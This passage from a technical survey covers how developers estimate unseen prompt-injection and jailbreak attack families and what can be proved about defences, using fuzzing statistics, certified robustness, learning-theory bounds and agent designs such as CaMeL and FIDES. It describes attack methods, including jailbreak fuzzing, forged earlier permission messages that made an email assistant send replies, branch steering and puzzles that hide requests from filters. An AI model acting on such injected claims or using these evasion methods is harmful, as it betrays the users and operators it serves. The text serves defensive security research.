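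Lee and Böhme describe the opposite bias, in which related pieces of code make Good-Turing overestimate the chance of a discovery. Estimates for an attacker that both learns and combines techniques are subject to both biases. Developers can't assume that the two cancel, because their relative size will change during training.

Learning can also make the attacker less varied. Suppose that after mode collapse, a trained attacker produces 10,000 more attacks from only two templates. Neither template is a singleton, so the estimated missing mass is zero. That estimate may be correct for the attacker, but it doesn't measure how the defender would handle the families the attacker has stopped using.

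One proposed rule for greybox fuzzing is to wait until the number of elements seen exactly once (singletons) equals the number seen exactly twice. The argument is that from then on, feedback doesn't distort the estimate much, and the number of singletons should be an upper limit on the number of unseen elements. The supporting theorem assumes that all elements are equally likely. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) set out a plan to test the rule on real programs and on artificial ones whose reachable code is fully known. A developer could usefully adapt this plan by building an artificial attacker with, say, 60 families at chosen frequencies and checking whether the estimators recover that number.

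To apply the statistics to a real loop, a developer should first freeze both the attacker and the defender. The attacker then writes each attack for a randomly chosen scenario, without access to earlier results. If it revises drafts against the defender, the whole sequence of drafts counts as one sample. These steps restore independence between samples, but the estimate then covers only that version of the attacker. The developer can test the estimate by drawing another batch. In the invented example, 10,000 further attacks should include about 12 from families missing from the first sample.

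### Retraining, labels and early stopping

Retraining changes the defender, so results from before and after an update can't be pooled. Ten rounds of 1,000 attacks, each followed by an update, are ten small samples from different systems rather than one sample of 10,000. For the same reason, applying the rule of three to 3,000 failed attacks on last week's defender doesn't bound the success rate against this week's. Retraining can also create new weaknesses, as it did with pasted text in early versions of Claude Opus 5.5.

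Conventional software has a similar problem. Microsoft Research's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* notes that once developers fix a bug, a second tester can no longer find it, and that new code changes the product under test. It adds that testers can account for both effects when the software has clearly separated versions. For an adversarial training loop, this would mean drawing a fresh sample for every release.

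Labels are a more awkward problem. A fuzzer can identify a code path exactly, but a language model has to judge which family an attack belongs to, and its mistakes distort these estimates as they do technique coverage. Suppose that 6 of the 12 singletons in the invented data are really misread examples of common families. Correcting them lowers the number of families seen from 40 to 34 and the number of singletons from 12 to 6. The missing mass falls from 0.0012 to 0.0006, and Chao1 falls from 52 to

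$$34+\frac{6^2}{2\times 6}=37.$$

Six wrong labels in 10,000 therefore account for 15 of the estimated 52 families. The 12 families seen once and the 6 seen twice appear in at most 24 texts, so a person could check their labels in an afternoon.

The opposite mistake is harder to find. If the labeller puts a new kind of attack into a familiar family, a singleton disappears and the estimates become too low. Reading the rare texts won't reveal this, so a person would also need to read a random sample of the rest.

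Labellers who must choose from a fixed taxonomy will always assign attacks from an unlisted family to a listed one. Good-Turing would then estimate only the chance of reaching a listed family not yet seen. For the estimate to include unlisted families, labellers must be able to report that an attack fits no entry on the list, and must group such attacks consistently.

Stopping at the first success also distorts the counts. Suppose two families both succeed in all 97 scenarios of a test, and the attacker always tries the same one first. The count is then 97 successes for that family and none for the other. Since there are no singletons among the successes, the estimated missing mass is zero, even though the other family also works in every scenario. AutoPI's published counts are unsuitable for these formulas because AutoPI stops at the first success and tries attacks in list order instead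 of drawing them at random.

### The cost of the next discovery

Adding computing power brings diminishing returns in finding new bugs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four processor-years of fuzzing on nearly 300 programs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs again, but finding each additional new bug within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines by a roughly constant factor.

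A simple model shows why. Suppose each attempt has a 1/10 chance of finding the first attack family, a 1/100 chance of finding the second, a 1/1,000 chance of finding the third, and so on. The attacker needs about 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts to find these three, so each new family takes ten times as many attempts as the one before. But an attacker that is twice as fast still finds any particular family in half the time.

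Böhme and Falk simulated increasingly large collections of machines by rescaling the time stamps of existing runs, so that what one machine had found in six hours stood for what eight machines would find in 45 minutes. This assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly, so the number of machines needed in practice would be higher. Both fuzzers in the study used coverage feedback, so the number needed grew this quickly even for tools that learn.

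The result is partly reassuring for defenders. In Böhme and Falk's illustration, Google finds nothing new on 25,000 machines, then moves to 2.5 million and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker running the same fuzzer for the same time would need about 250 million machines to find five more. If language-model attackers followed the same pattern, a developer with far more computing power than its adversaries could stay well ahead of those using a similar attacker.

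No one has shown that fuzzing statistics apply to unseen attack families. Comparing fuzzing with adversarial training also assumes that retraining eliminates an attack family as a fix removes a bug, but retraining often only makes the family less effective. And an outsider who thinks of a different method avoids the increasing effort that the developer's search requires.

### What AI red teams have borrowed

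Researchers have applied fuzzing's search methods to language models, but mostly not its statistics. GPTFuzzer, from 2023, starts with human-written jailbreak templates, uses a language model to vary or combine them, and keeps the variants that work. AgentVigil, from 2025, applies a similar process to indirect prompt injection and uses a tree search to choose which template to vary next. Both papers' main results are attack success rates, which don't estimate how many attack families the search missed.

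Red-teaming researchers do not appear to have used Good-Turing or Chao1 in 2025 or 2026 to estimate the number of unseen attack families. Kaur's zero-success calculations come closest. Elsewhere in language-model research, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses Good-Turing bounds in a theory of why models state falsehoods, and *Forking* (2026) uses the same idea to study which continuations of a text are new to a model in training. One such estimator in *Forking* tracked how novelty changed with context frequency but underestimated the amount of novelty. A red team that pools results from many scenarios could make a similar error.

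Another group of methods forecasts how bad the worst case will be, instead of how many kinds of attack remain. For each query, researchers estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful response. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of queries for which this probability is at most $\tau$. If deployment brings $n$ independent queries from the same source, the chance that at least one exceeds $\tau$ is

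$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

If one query in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance of meeting at least one in 50,000 queries is about 39%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably contain none, so researchers have to extrapolate from the riskiest queries they observed. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, provides standard distributions for this extrapolation. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) uses it to estimate the risk that further fuzzing of software will reveal a larger difference in behaviour than any seen so far.

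*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tested such forecasts for misuse. It used between 100 and 1,000 evaluation queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. The extreme-value method had an average absolute error of 1.67 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 2.37 for a method that assumed a log-normal distribution. An error of 1.67 is a factor of about five if the logarithms are natural, or about 47 if they are base ten. Using 1,000 evaluation queries instead of 100 reduced the error at every deployment size.

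These forecasts could help a developer judge whether a failure that never occurred in testing is likely to occur at scale. They apply to new queries from the same source as the test queries, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes explicit for its version of the method. They therefore don't cover attackers who send queries that ordinary users never would. They also don't predict which attack family the worst query will belong to.

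### Families the attacker never writes

A family that this attacker can't produce has $p_c=0$, so it adds nothing to the missing mass and doesn't affect the estimate, however many attacks the developer samples. Similarly, Böhme says in a footnote to *STADS* that the statistical claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files and its ways of altering them. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) also note in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach.

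Kaur's framework leads to the same conclusion. A clean test is evidence only if the procedure is more likely to succeed against an unsafe model than against a safe one. If the attacker never writes attacks from a certain family, its success rate with that family is zero against both kinds of model. Then $\Lambda=1$, and even a million clean trials provide no evidence about that family.

A bound can carry over to a different attacker if the two are similar enough. Suppose the second attacker produces each unseen family at most $k$ times as often as the first. Then

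$$M_{\text{second}}\le k\,M_{\text{first}}.$$

If the upper limit is 0.0065, as in the invented data, and $k=10$, at most 6.5% of the second attacker's output would come from families missing from the developer's sample. But estimating $k$ for families that nobody has seen would require knowing how often each attacker produces them. If the first attacker never writes a family that the second one does, no finite value of $k$ is large enough.

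A second attacker can at least show that the first one missed something. Suppose one attacker finds 30 families and another finds 20, with 15 in common. The first attacker then found 75% of the second's families. If the two search independently and each family is equally easy to find, we can estimate that the first attacker also found 75% of all families. The estimated total is $30/0.75=40$, of which the two attackers together have found 35.

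Two attackers built on similar language models will probably favour the same families, so their overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. Attackers with different designs, or people working without access to the automated results, would provide a better check. The estimate still excludes any family that neither attacker can produce.

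## What adversarial-example theory proves about a trained model

A mathematical proof can cover attack families that sampling misses because the developer's attacker never writes them. But someone must first define the set of attacks, and each proof also needs assumptions about the model, the attacker or the data. Most of the relevant theorems come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker altered so that a classifier gets them wrong.

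### A certified radius around an image

Randomized smoothing turns any image classifier into one with a provable guarantee of robustness. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies with random noise added to every pixel, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives exactly how much protection this provides.

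Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the original classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability that it gives the runner-up. The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. No attack smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is $0.25\times(2.326+2.326)$, or about 1.16. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, an attack of size 1 could turn one black pixel white or change 100 pixels by a tenth of the range.

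The guarantee holds because a small attack barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues identified the original classifier for which a given move would do the most damage. With two classes, an attack of size $\lVert\delta\rVert$ still leaves the top answer with a probability of at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

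In the example, an attack of size 1 leaves it with at least $\Phi(2.326-2)$, or about 63%, which is still a majority. At size 1.16, this lower bound falls to 50% and the guarantee no longer holds.

The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker found the change. It therefore covers every change within the radius, including those found by methods nobody has invented yet, and none outside it. Shifting a high-contrast picture sideways by one pixel can exceed the radius even though a person would hardly notice. A second theorem shows that these two probabilities can't support a larger radius, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same probabilities would fail. The classifier being tested may still resist that change, but the certificate can't confirm it.

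Smoothing lowers accuracy and takes a lot of computing. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier with $\sigma=0.5$ classified 57% of unaltered images correctly, and for 37% of images its answer was both correct and certified within a radius of 1. Doubling the noise allowed certificates out to a radius of 3 for 12% of images but reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 44%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds because it required 100,000 noisy copies. The probabilities are estimated from those copies, so each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

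Smoothing doesn't require an attacker-defender loop, though a loop can improve the result. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes work that added adversarial training to smoothing and obtained larger certified radii. Other researchers have certified regions of different shapes. The developer still chooses the region in each case.

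### Swapping words and deleting tokens

Certificates for text cover a limited set of edits, because text has no natural equivalent of a small pixel change. One kind uses a list of acceptable synonyms for each word and covers every text that an attacker could make by substituting them. If ten words in a message have five synonyms each, there are $6^{10}$ versions, or about 60 million, but the proof needn't check them one at a time. Suppose a simple classifier adds up a score for each word, the message is 3 points above the threshold, and no swap can lower the score by more than 0.2. Ten swaps can then lower it by at most 2, so no combination of swaps can change the classification. Neural networks need more elaborate bounds, and the proof doesn't cover attacks that use words outside the list.

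Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot has no reason to keep the changes small or hard to notice. Their method, erase-and-check, assumes the attacker can add any tokens (words or word fragments), up to a fixed number. It relies on a safety filter, a separate model that labels text as harmful or safe.

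Erase-and-check's guarantee against suffixes has a short proof. Suppose the filter flags a harmful request $P$, and the attacker sends $P+\alpha$, where the suffix $\alpha$ has $m$ tokens and $m\le d$. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole text and on each version with the last $1, 2, \dots, d$ tokens removed, and rejects the text if the filter flags any of these. Removing the last $m$ tokens leaves exactly $P$, which the filter flags, so erase-and-check rejects $P+\alpha$.

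The content of $\alpha$ plays no part in this argument, so a suffix from a future attack algorithm is no better than one from GCG. The same reasoning works for tokens added elsewhere, but the procedure then has to try many more deletions. For a received text of 100 tokens, the number of filter calls is:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Most tokens added | Filter calls |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
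| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
| Anywhere, not necessarily together | 3 | 166,751 |
| Anywhere, not necessarily together | 20 | More than $5\times10^{20}$ |

The total of 166,751 consists of the full text plus every version with one, two or three tokens removed ($1+100+4{,}950+161{,}700$). If the original request has 100 tokens and the attacker adds three, the total rises to 182,208.

More checks also create more chances for a false alarm. With Llama 2 as the filter, erase-and-check passed 97% of safe prompts when it removed up to 20 tokens from the end, but accuracy fell faster when it tried removing blocks throughout the prompt. A small classifier, which Kumar and colleagues trained partly on shortened versions of safe prompts, did better. With this filter, erase-and-check passed 99.2% of 120 safe prompts when it tried every deletion of up to six tokens, though each prompt took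 28 seconds on average.

The certificate covers only harmful requests that the filter flags in their plain form. The small classifier flagged all 120 harmful test prompts, so Kumar and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 100%. If those prompts were a random sample from some source, the filter could still miss up to about 2.5% of that source's prompts, at 95% confidence.

Developers can save time by checking only a random sample of the shortened versions of a prompt, but they lose the proof. Without any erasing, 12-token suffixes defeated the small classifier every time. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions brought detection back above 90% for suffixes of up to 20 tokens, at 0.03 seconds per prompt. However, this result was measured against only one attack algorithm.

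### Why an edit budget misses most families

Erase-and-check works because deleting the attacker's tokens recovers a request that the filter flags. A paraphrase replaces tokens instead of adding them, so deletion can't restore the original wording. Role-play often rewrites the request too, and when it doesn't, it can surround the request with hundreds of extra tokens. A developer could raise the limit on erased tokens, but the filter would then have to check a huge number of fragments of every long, harmless message.

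When an attacker plants a document, the user's request is safe and the attacker adds the harmful part, which is the reverse of the case the theorem covers. Deleting the addition leaves the harmless request, so the theorem does not guarantee that the filter will flag anything.

Certificates cover texts within a fixed number of edits of the original because anyone can check the count. Proving something about a set defined by meaning, such as every text that makes the same request, would require an exact test of whether two texts make the same request, and that test would also have to withstand attack.

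### From the attacks in training to other attacks

Some theorems connect robustness to one set of attacks with robustness to another. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) take this approach in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. They split a model into a feature extractor $h$, which turns the input into a vector of numbers, and a final classifier that uses this vector. Let $S(x)$ contain the training attacks on input $x$, and let $T(x)$ be a larger set that includes them. The variation of the features over the larger set is

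$$V_T(h)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{a,b\in T(x)}\lVert h(a)-h(b)\rVert\right].$$

If a change of one unit in the features can change the loss by at most $K$, then the average worst-case losses satisfy

$$L_T\le L_S+K\,V_T(h).$$

The bound holds because the worst attack in $S(x)$ and the worst attack in $T(x)$ both belong to $T(x)$, so their features can't be further apart than the maximum in the definition of variation. With a training loss of 0.05, $K=2$ and a variation of 0.1, the loss on the larger set is at most 0.25.

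This guarantee covers unseen attacks, but it depends on knowing $V_T(h)$, which requires finding the worst pair of attacks in a set the developer hasn't seen. Dai and colleagues therefore penalise variation over the training attacks, which can be estimated, and look for conditions under which small variation over those attacks implies small variation over the larger set. They prove this implication for certain linear feature extractors, but nobody has proved it for a language model and the set of all misleading documents.

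Robustness to one attack family can conflict with robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove this for an artificial classification problem in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. Each input has one strong feature, which usually matches the correct class, and many weak features, each of which is slightly correlated with it. One attacker can make a large change to a single feature, while the other can make a small change to every feature.

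The second attacker can take an input from the positive class and push all its weak features to the negative side. The first attacker can take an input from the negative class and flip its strong feature. Both attacked inputs then have a strong feature that usually points to the positive class and weak features that lean negative, and their distributions are exactly the same. Any answer a classifier gives for such an input is wrong for one of the two classes, so its error rates under the two attacks average at least 50%.

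A classifier can do well against either attacker alone by relying on features that attacker can't reach, but adding the second attacker to training can't produce a classifier that resists both. The theorem refutes the general assumption that a training loop with enough attack families must eventually produce a defender that resists them all. It applies to data with this structure, and doesn't show that role-play and forged tool output conflict in the same way.

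### Counting the attacks a learner needs

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies the loop between attacker and defender. The learning algorithm isn't told which changes the attacker can make to an input. Its only information about them comes from the attacks it receives, much as a developer's does.

For example, suppose a learner has 1,024 candidate defenders, and at least one gives the right answer on every input, attacked or not. The learner answers each input by a majority vote among the remaining candidates. When an attack succeeds, the learner discards every candidate that gave the wrong answer, which is at least half of them. Ten successful attacks would leave only one candidate, which is never wrong. The attacker can therefore succeed at most ten times, whichever attack families it uses and however often it switches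 between them.

For larger classes of candidates, including infinite ones, the Littlestone dimension replaces the ten. It is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some candidate is always right. Montasser and colleagues use it to prove different guarantees for different kinds of attacker.

The strongest guarantee needs a perfect attacker, which finds a successful attack whenever one exists and otherwise confirms that there is none. The learner goes through its training examples, updates after every successful attack, and repeats until it completes a full pass without one. In the simple case, at most ten passes can include a success, so with 1,000 training examples the learner needs no more than 11 passes and 11,000 queries. If $\ell$ is the Littlestone dimension, then a number of training examples proportional to

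$$\frac{\ell+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough to ensure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new examples have any successful attack. This covers every attack in the unknown set, which makes it the closest theorem to the guarantee that developers would like from a loop.

With an imperfect attacker, the learner can still limit the attacker's total number of successes to the Littlestone dimension, provided that it learns the right answer after each one and keeps updating. This bound holds even if the attacker changes its methods at any time, but it doesn't determine when the successes will happen. If the bound is ten, a system that has failed nine times could run for years before failing again, so a long period without failures doesn't prove that there will be no more.

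Developers usually train a model before releasing it. The learner can then keep each version until an attack succeeds and release the first version that survives 537 independent attacks. In the simple case there are at most 11 versions. A version that fails more than 1% of the time survives that many attacks with probability below $0.99^{537}$, or about 0.45%, so the chance of releasing one that bad is below 5% across all 11. The guarantee covers only future attacks by the same, unchanged attacker. Montasser and colleagues leave open when robustness to the training attacker carries over to a different attacker after release, which is the question that matters for unseen attack families.

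More ordinary data provably can't always replace attacks. One example is a classifier that labels a number as positive if it lies on one side of a cutoff, with 1,024 possible cutoffs. Some attacker can succeed about five times against any learner, even one that knows exactly how ordinary inputs are distributed, because the learner has to see attacks to find out what the attacker can change.

### Premises that language-model loops lack

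The strongest theorem requires a perfect attacker, one that can confirm when no attack exists. No language-model attacker can do this. Google's general attacker, for example, missed more than a third of the scenarios known to be breakable on Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the learner cannot treat a failed search by such an attacker as confirmation that no attack exists.

The halving argument also assumes that some candidate resists every attack, which is not true in Tramèr and Boneh's example. For such cases, Montasser and colleagues give a weaker guarantee that a learner with a perfect attacker can get its failure rate down to about twice the lowest that any model in the class can achieve. If the best model in the class fails on 5% of examples, the guaranteed failure rate is about 10%.

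Even with a flawless candidate, the bound would be too large to be useful for a modern model. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has at most $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so the halving argument limits successful attacks only to 112 billion. The Littlestone dimension of the class might be much smaller, but nobody knows its value for a large language model.

Real training doesn't discard candidates either. It adjusts one set of parameters to respond better to recent attacks, and can undo resistance the model gained earlier. The halving learner also needs a correct label for every successful attack, because one wrong label could eliminate the only flawless candidate. In adversarial training loops for agents, another language model often judges whether the agent acted correctly, and these judges make mistakes. Montasser and colleagues note that, when they wrote, there was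 no known formal guarantee that ordinary adversarial training generalises even to future attacks by the attacker used in training.

### Permission to abstain

A model that must answer every input can't have a general guarantee against arbitrary inputs, because an attacker can find one mistake and repeat it. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by letting the model abstain. The test inputs don't have to resemble the training data or be small changes to it. The attacker may know the training data, the trained classifier and the whole algorithm.

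The algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier $h$ on labelled examples and then receives a batch of unlabelled test inputs. It searches for another classifier in the same class that agrees with $h$ on the training data but often disagrees with it on the test batch. It rejects the inputs on which they disagree, then repeats the search on the remaining inputs. It stops when no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a small share of the batch.

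This limits errors because the true labelling rule, which agrees with $h$ on all the training data, is one of the alternatives. If $h$ were wrong on many of the remaining test inputs, the true rule would disagree with $h$ there, and Rejectron would not have stopped.

With $n$ training examples, $n$ test inputs and a class of complexity $d$, the error rate on the test batch is at most

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

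with probability at least $1-\delta$. The complexity measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The same bound applies to the share of ordinary inputs that Rejectron rejects. For $d=10$ and a million examples of each kind, $\varepsilon^*$ is about 2%. For 10,000 of each, it is about 17%.

These bounds are too weak for a large language model, whose VC dimension is probably very large. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes the combined rate of errors and rejections can't shrink faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to a constant, so halving it takes four times as much data. The error rate is also an average over the batch, so if one attack family makes up 1% of the inputs, every attack in that family could succeed while the error rate stays within 2%.

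Rejectron's rejection rate is bounded only on inputs that resemble the training data. It may reject every attack, which would be fine, but it may also reject every harmless request of an unfamiliar kind. An agent might abstain by stopping to ask the user, and a user with an unusual job might then have to answer constantly.

The algorithm also needs the whole batch before it can reject any input. A company could use it to review yesterday's emails, but an agent that has just opened one email can't wait for a million more. Finally, the theorem assumes that the correct answer depends only on the input and doesn't change between training and testing. This is doubtful for prompt injection, since the same sentence can be a genuine instruction in one situation and an attack in another.

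### Prompts that bring out rare behaviour

Other theorems establish limits on what any defence of a certain kind can achieve. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) prove one in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. The theorem requires more than a non-zero probability of a behaviour to guarantee that some prompt will bring it out, although it is often summarised as if that were enough.

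It treats the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight $\alpha$, and a well-behaved one. A prompt $s$ changes the odds between them in the same way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses:

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_{\text{bad}}(s)}{P_{\text{good}}(s)}.$$

If the attacker writes text that the bad component is more likely to produce than the rest of the model, each sentence raises that component's odds. Suppose its starting weight $\alpha$ is one in a million and each sentence multiplies the odds by $e$ (about 2.7). After 19 sentences, the bad component has more than 99% of the weight. If safety training made $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only seven more sentences.

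The argument fails if the two components don't remain distinguishable. For example, a model might produce a harmful sentence at random once in a million responses, whatever the prompt. The behaviour then has a non-zero probability that no prompt can increase. The theorem also doesn't rule out preventing the behaviour with training that removes the bad component entirely, a length limit that keeps prompts too short for the attack, or a separate filter that stops the prompt or the response. It assumes that the attacker can write as much of the context as necessary, which someone who controls one paragraph of a web page can't do.

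### Filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can work, because attackers can easily construct harmful prompts that the filter can't tell from harmless ones. It also describes a setting in which filtering the output is infeasible.

The proof for prompts uses cryptography. The attacker hides a request inside a puzzle that takes a set amount of computation to solve. The model has enough computing power to solve the puzzle and answer the request, but the filter, which must use less computation than the model, doesn't. Under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, the filter can't distinguish the puzzle from harmless random text.

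Erase-and-check's certificate assumes that the filter flags the original request, so it doesn't cover requests that the filter misses. Ball and colleagues construct requests that a lower-compute filter can't flag, so their theorem doesn't contradict the erase-and-check theorem.

The result concerns the existence of such models and doesn't show that a particular chatbot would solve the puzzle and comply. It doesn't rule out a filter with as much computing power as the model, or a model that decodes the request, recognises it and refuses. A filter with less computing power than the model can stop many ordinary attacks, but a developer can't expect it to guarantee coverage of every prompt the model can understand.

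### When an attack looks exactly like a real request

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the most relevant negative result for agents. Suppose an agent reads an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the request if the approval is real, but not if an attacker invented it. Assume that everything the agent can observe, including the results of any checks, is identical in both cases.

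The agent must then act with the same probability $p$ in both situations. It carries out the attack with probability $p$ and blocks the genuine request with probability $1-p$. Since

$$p+(1-p)=1,$$

at least one of these error rates is 50% or more. An agent that falls for the false approval only 10% of the time must block the real one 90% of the time. This is the same kind of collision as in Tramèr and Boneh's example, where two attacked inputs become identical but need different answers.

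More adversarial training can't remove this conflict, however many attack families it includes, because the agent lacks the information to make a better decision. The agent can lower the attack success rate on such cases only by blocking more requests.

The theorem doesn't prove that such a pair of situations exists for every agent, so the paper's title claims more than the paper proves. The paper acknowledges this and adds that a reliable check can make the two situations distinguishable. For example, the agent could look up the approval in the company's records, verify a digital signature or ask the user. The paper also argues, more broadly and informally, that attackers can invent an open-ended range of claims, while each check covers only some of them. That is plausible for an agent with wide duties, but less convincing for one that handles a single kind of refund and can verify every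 approval. The theorem also doesn't rule out limiting the agent's permissions, which can prevent serious harm even when the agent believes a false claim.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how easily an attacker can create a convincing context. Their target was an email assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the user had asked only to read or summarise messages. A fixed set of emails that falsely claimed authorisation made it send a reply less than 1% of the time. An attacker that could revise its emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by inventing an earlier message in which the user gave permission. The best of these emails, unchanged, succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4.

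The experiment is only weak evidence that the conflict is unavoidable. Searching the user's sent mail might have exposed the invented message, but the assistant's only tool could only send email. It was also instructed not to ask the user before sending, which removed the simplest way to check whether a permission was real.

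## What can be proved about the system around the model

A designer can also accept that the model will sometimes believe a hostile text, and limit what the agent can do when it does. Researchers can prove properties of the agent's tools, permissions and data flows because these are ordinary software and, unlike the set of misleading texts, have an exact definition.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design published in 2025, follows Willison's suggestion of splitting an agent between two language models, one that gives the orders and one that reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

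1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program containing every tool call the task might need, including any branches.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When a tool returns outside data, the interpreter stores it in a variable along with a record of where it came from. The planning model never sees the contents.
3. If the task requires someone to understand the data, the program passes the variable to a quarantined model, which can return text but can't call the agent's tools.
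4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call against a security policy, using the records attached to the arguments and to the data they came from.

Take the earlier scenario in which a user wants a summary of an article sent to Alice, and an attacker controls some text on the article's page. If the user supplies the link, the program might look like this in simplified form:

```
page = fetch(article_link)
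summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", page)
send_message("Alice", summary)
```

Suppose the page tells the agent to email the user's files to an outside address. The planning model never reads the page, so it can't add an email step in response. The hostile text may fool the quarantined model completely, but that model has no email tool. The program's last line then calls the email tool to send Alice the summary. Alice's name came from the user and the summary came from a web page, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message will permit the call, and Alice will get the summary while the files stay private.

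In the original scenario, however, the attacker wanted Alice to receive a phishing link. The hostile text only has to make the quarantined model put the link in the summary, which the program will then send as planned. A policy could reject messages that contain links from untrusted pages, but it would also reject honest summaries that cite their sources, and it wouldn't catch a false phone number.

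### The property and its proof

CaMeL aims at control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define as keeping the agent within a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Let $u$ be that trusted information, $\pi(u)$ the program that the planning model writes, and $d$ the untrusted data. If $\mathrm{Paths}(P)$ is the set of tool-call sequences that a program $P$ permits, ignoring the arguments, the property is

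$$\mathrm{calls}(u,d)\in\mathrm{Paths}(\pi(u))\quad\text{for every } d.$$

This guarantee holds because the planning model doesn't receive $d$, so $d$ can't affect the program, and the interpreter runs nothing else. The argument doesn't depend on what $d$ contains, so it covers every attack family, including those nobody has invented. Unlike the certificate for erase-and-check, it needs no limit on the length of the text.

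The proof depends on a correct interpreter, trustworthy tool descriptions and a planning model that receives no untrusted text. Damianakis and Psounis note that rewriting an injection can't test designs like CaMeL, because they resist injected text by construction. Testers would learn more by looking for errors in the interpreter, the policy and the records of where data came from.

### What a hostile text can still change

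Untrusted data can still influence which branch of the plan the agent takes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) treats this as a violation of a separate property, data-flow integrity. An agent has this property if untrusted data cannot determine which authorised branch the agent takes or set the security-critical details of an action.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a graphical interface and finds that it keeps control-flow integrity but remains vulnerable to branch steering. For example, a malicious advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can get the agent to click it, because the plan already includes a step for closing cookie notices.

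Even so, fixing the plan makes the problem much smaller. A program with three yes-or-no checks on untrusted data has at most $2^3=8$ paths, and a developer can inspect all of them but can't inspect every possible text. Arguments are harder to inspect. A program that pays the amount on an invoice may have only one path, but an attacker who writes the invoice can make the program pay any amount unless a policy caps the payment.

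The policy can also be wrong. If it lets the agent send a confidential file to anyone in the company, the interpreter will enforce that rule as written. And the planning model may misinterpret the user's request and write the wrong program even without an attack.

### FIDES and tasks that depend on the data

The steps of some tasks can't be fixed in advance. If a user asks an agent to do whatever is on today's to-do list, the agent has to read the list before it can plan. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that handles some of these cases.

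FIDES labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it, and combined data gets the stricter label. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary. Before a tool call, FIDES can check that untrusted data did not influence a consequential action and that everyone who will receive the data may read it.

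Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time. Its planning model sees trusted results directly, while untrusted ones stay hidden in variables. For example, a user might ask it to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. A quarantined model reads the emails and must answer yes or no. The planning model sees only that answer, which is too short to carry an instruction. A second query extracts the meeting's details into another hidden variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker can still create an unwanted event by sending a fake meeting request, but can't make the agent forward the mailbox.

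Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right steps depend on the data. By their percentages, this is true of about 20 of the 97 tasks, including 16 of the 37 in banking and Slack. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and a strict policy blocks these tasks by design.

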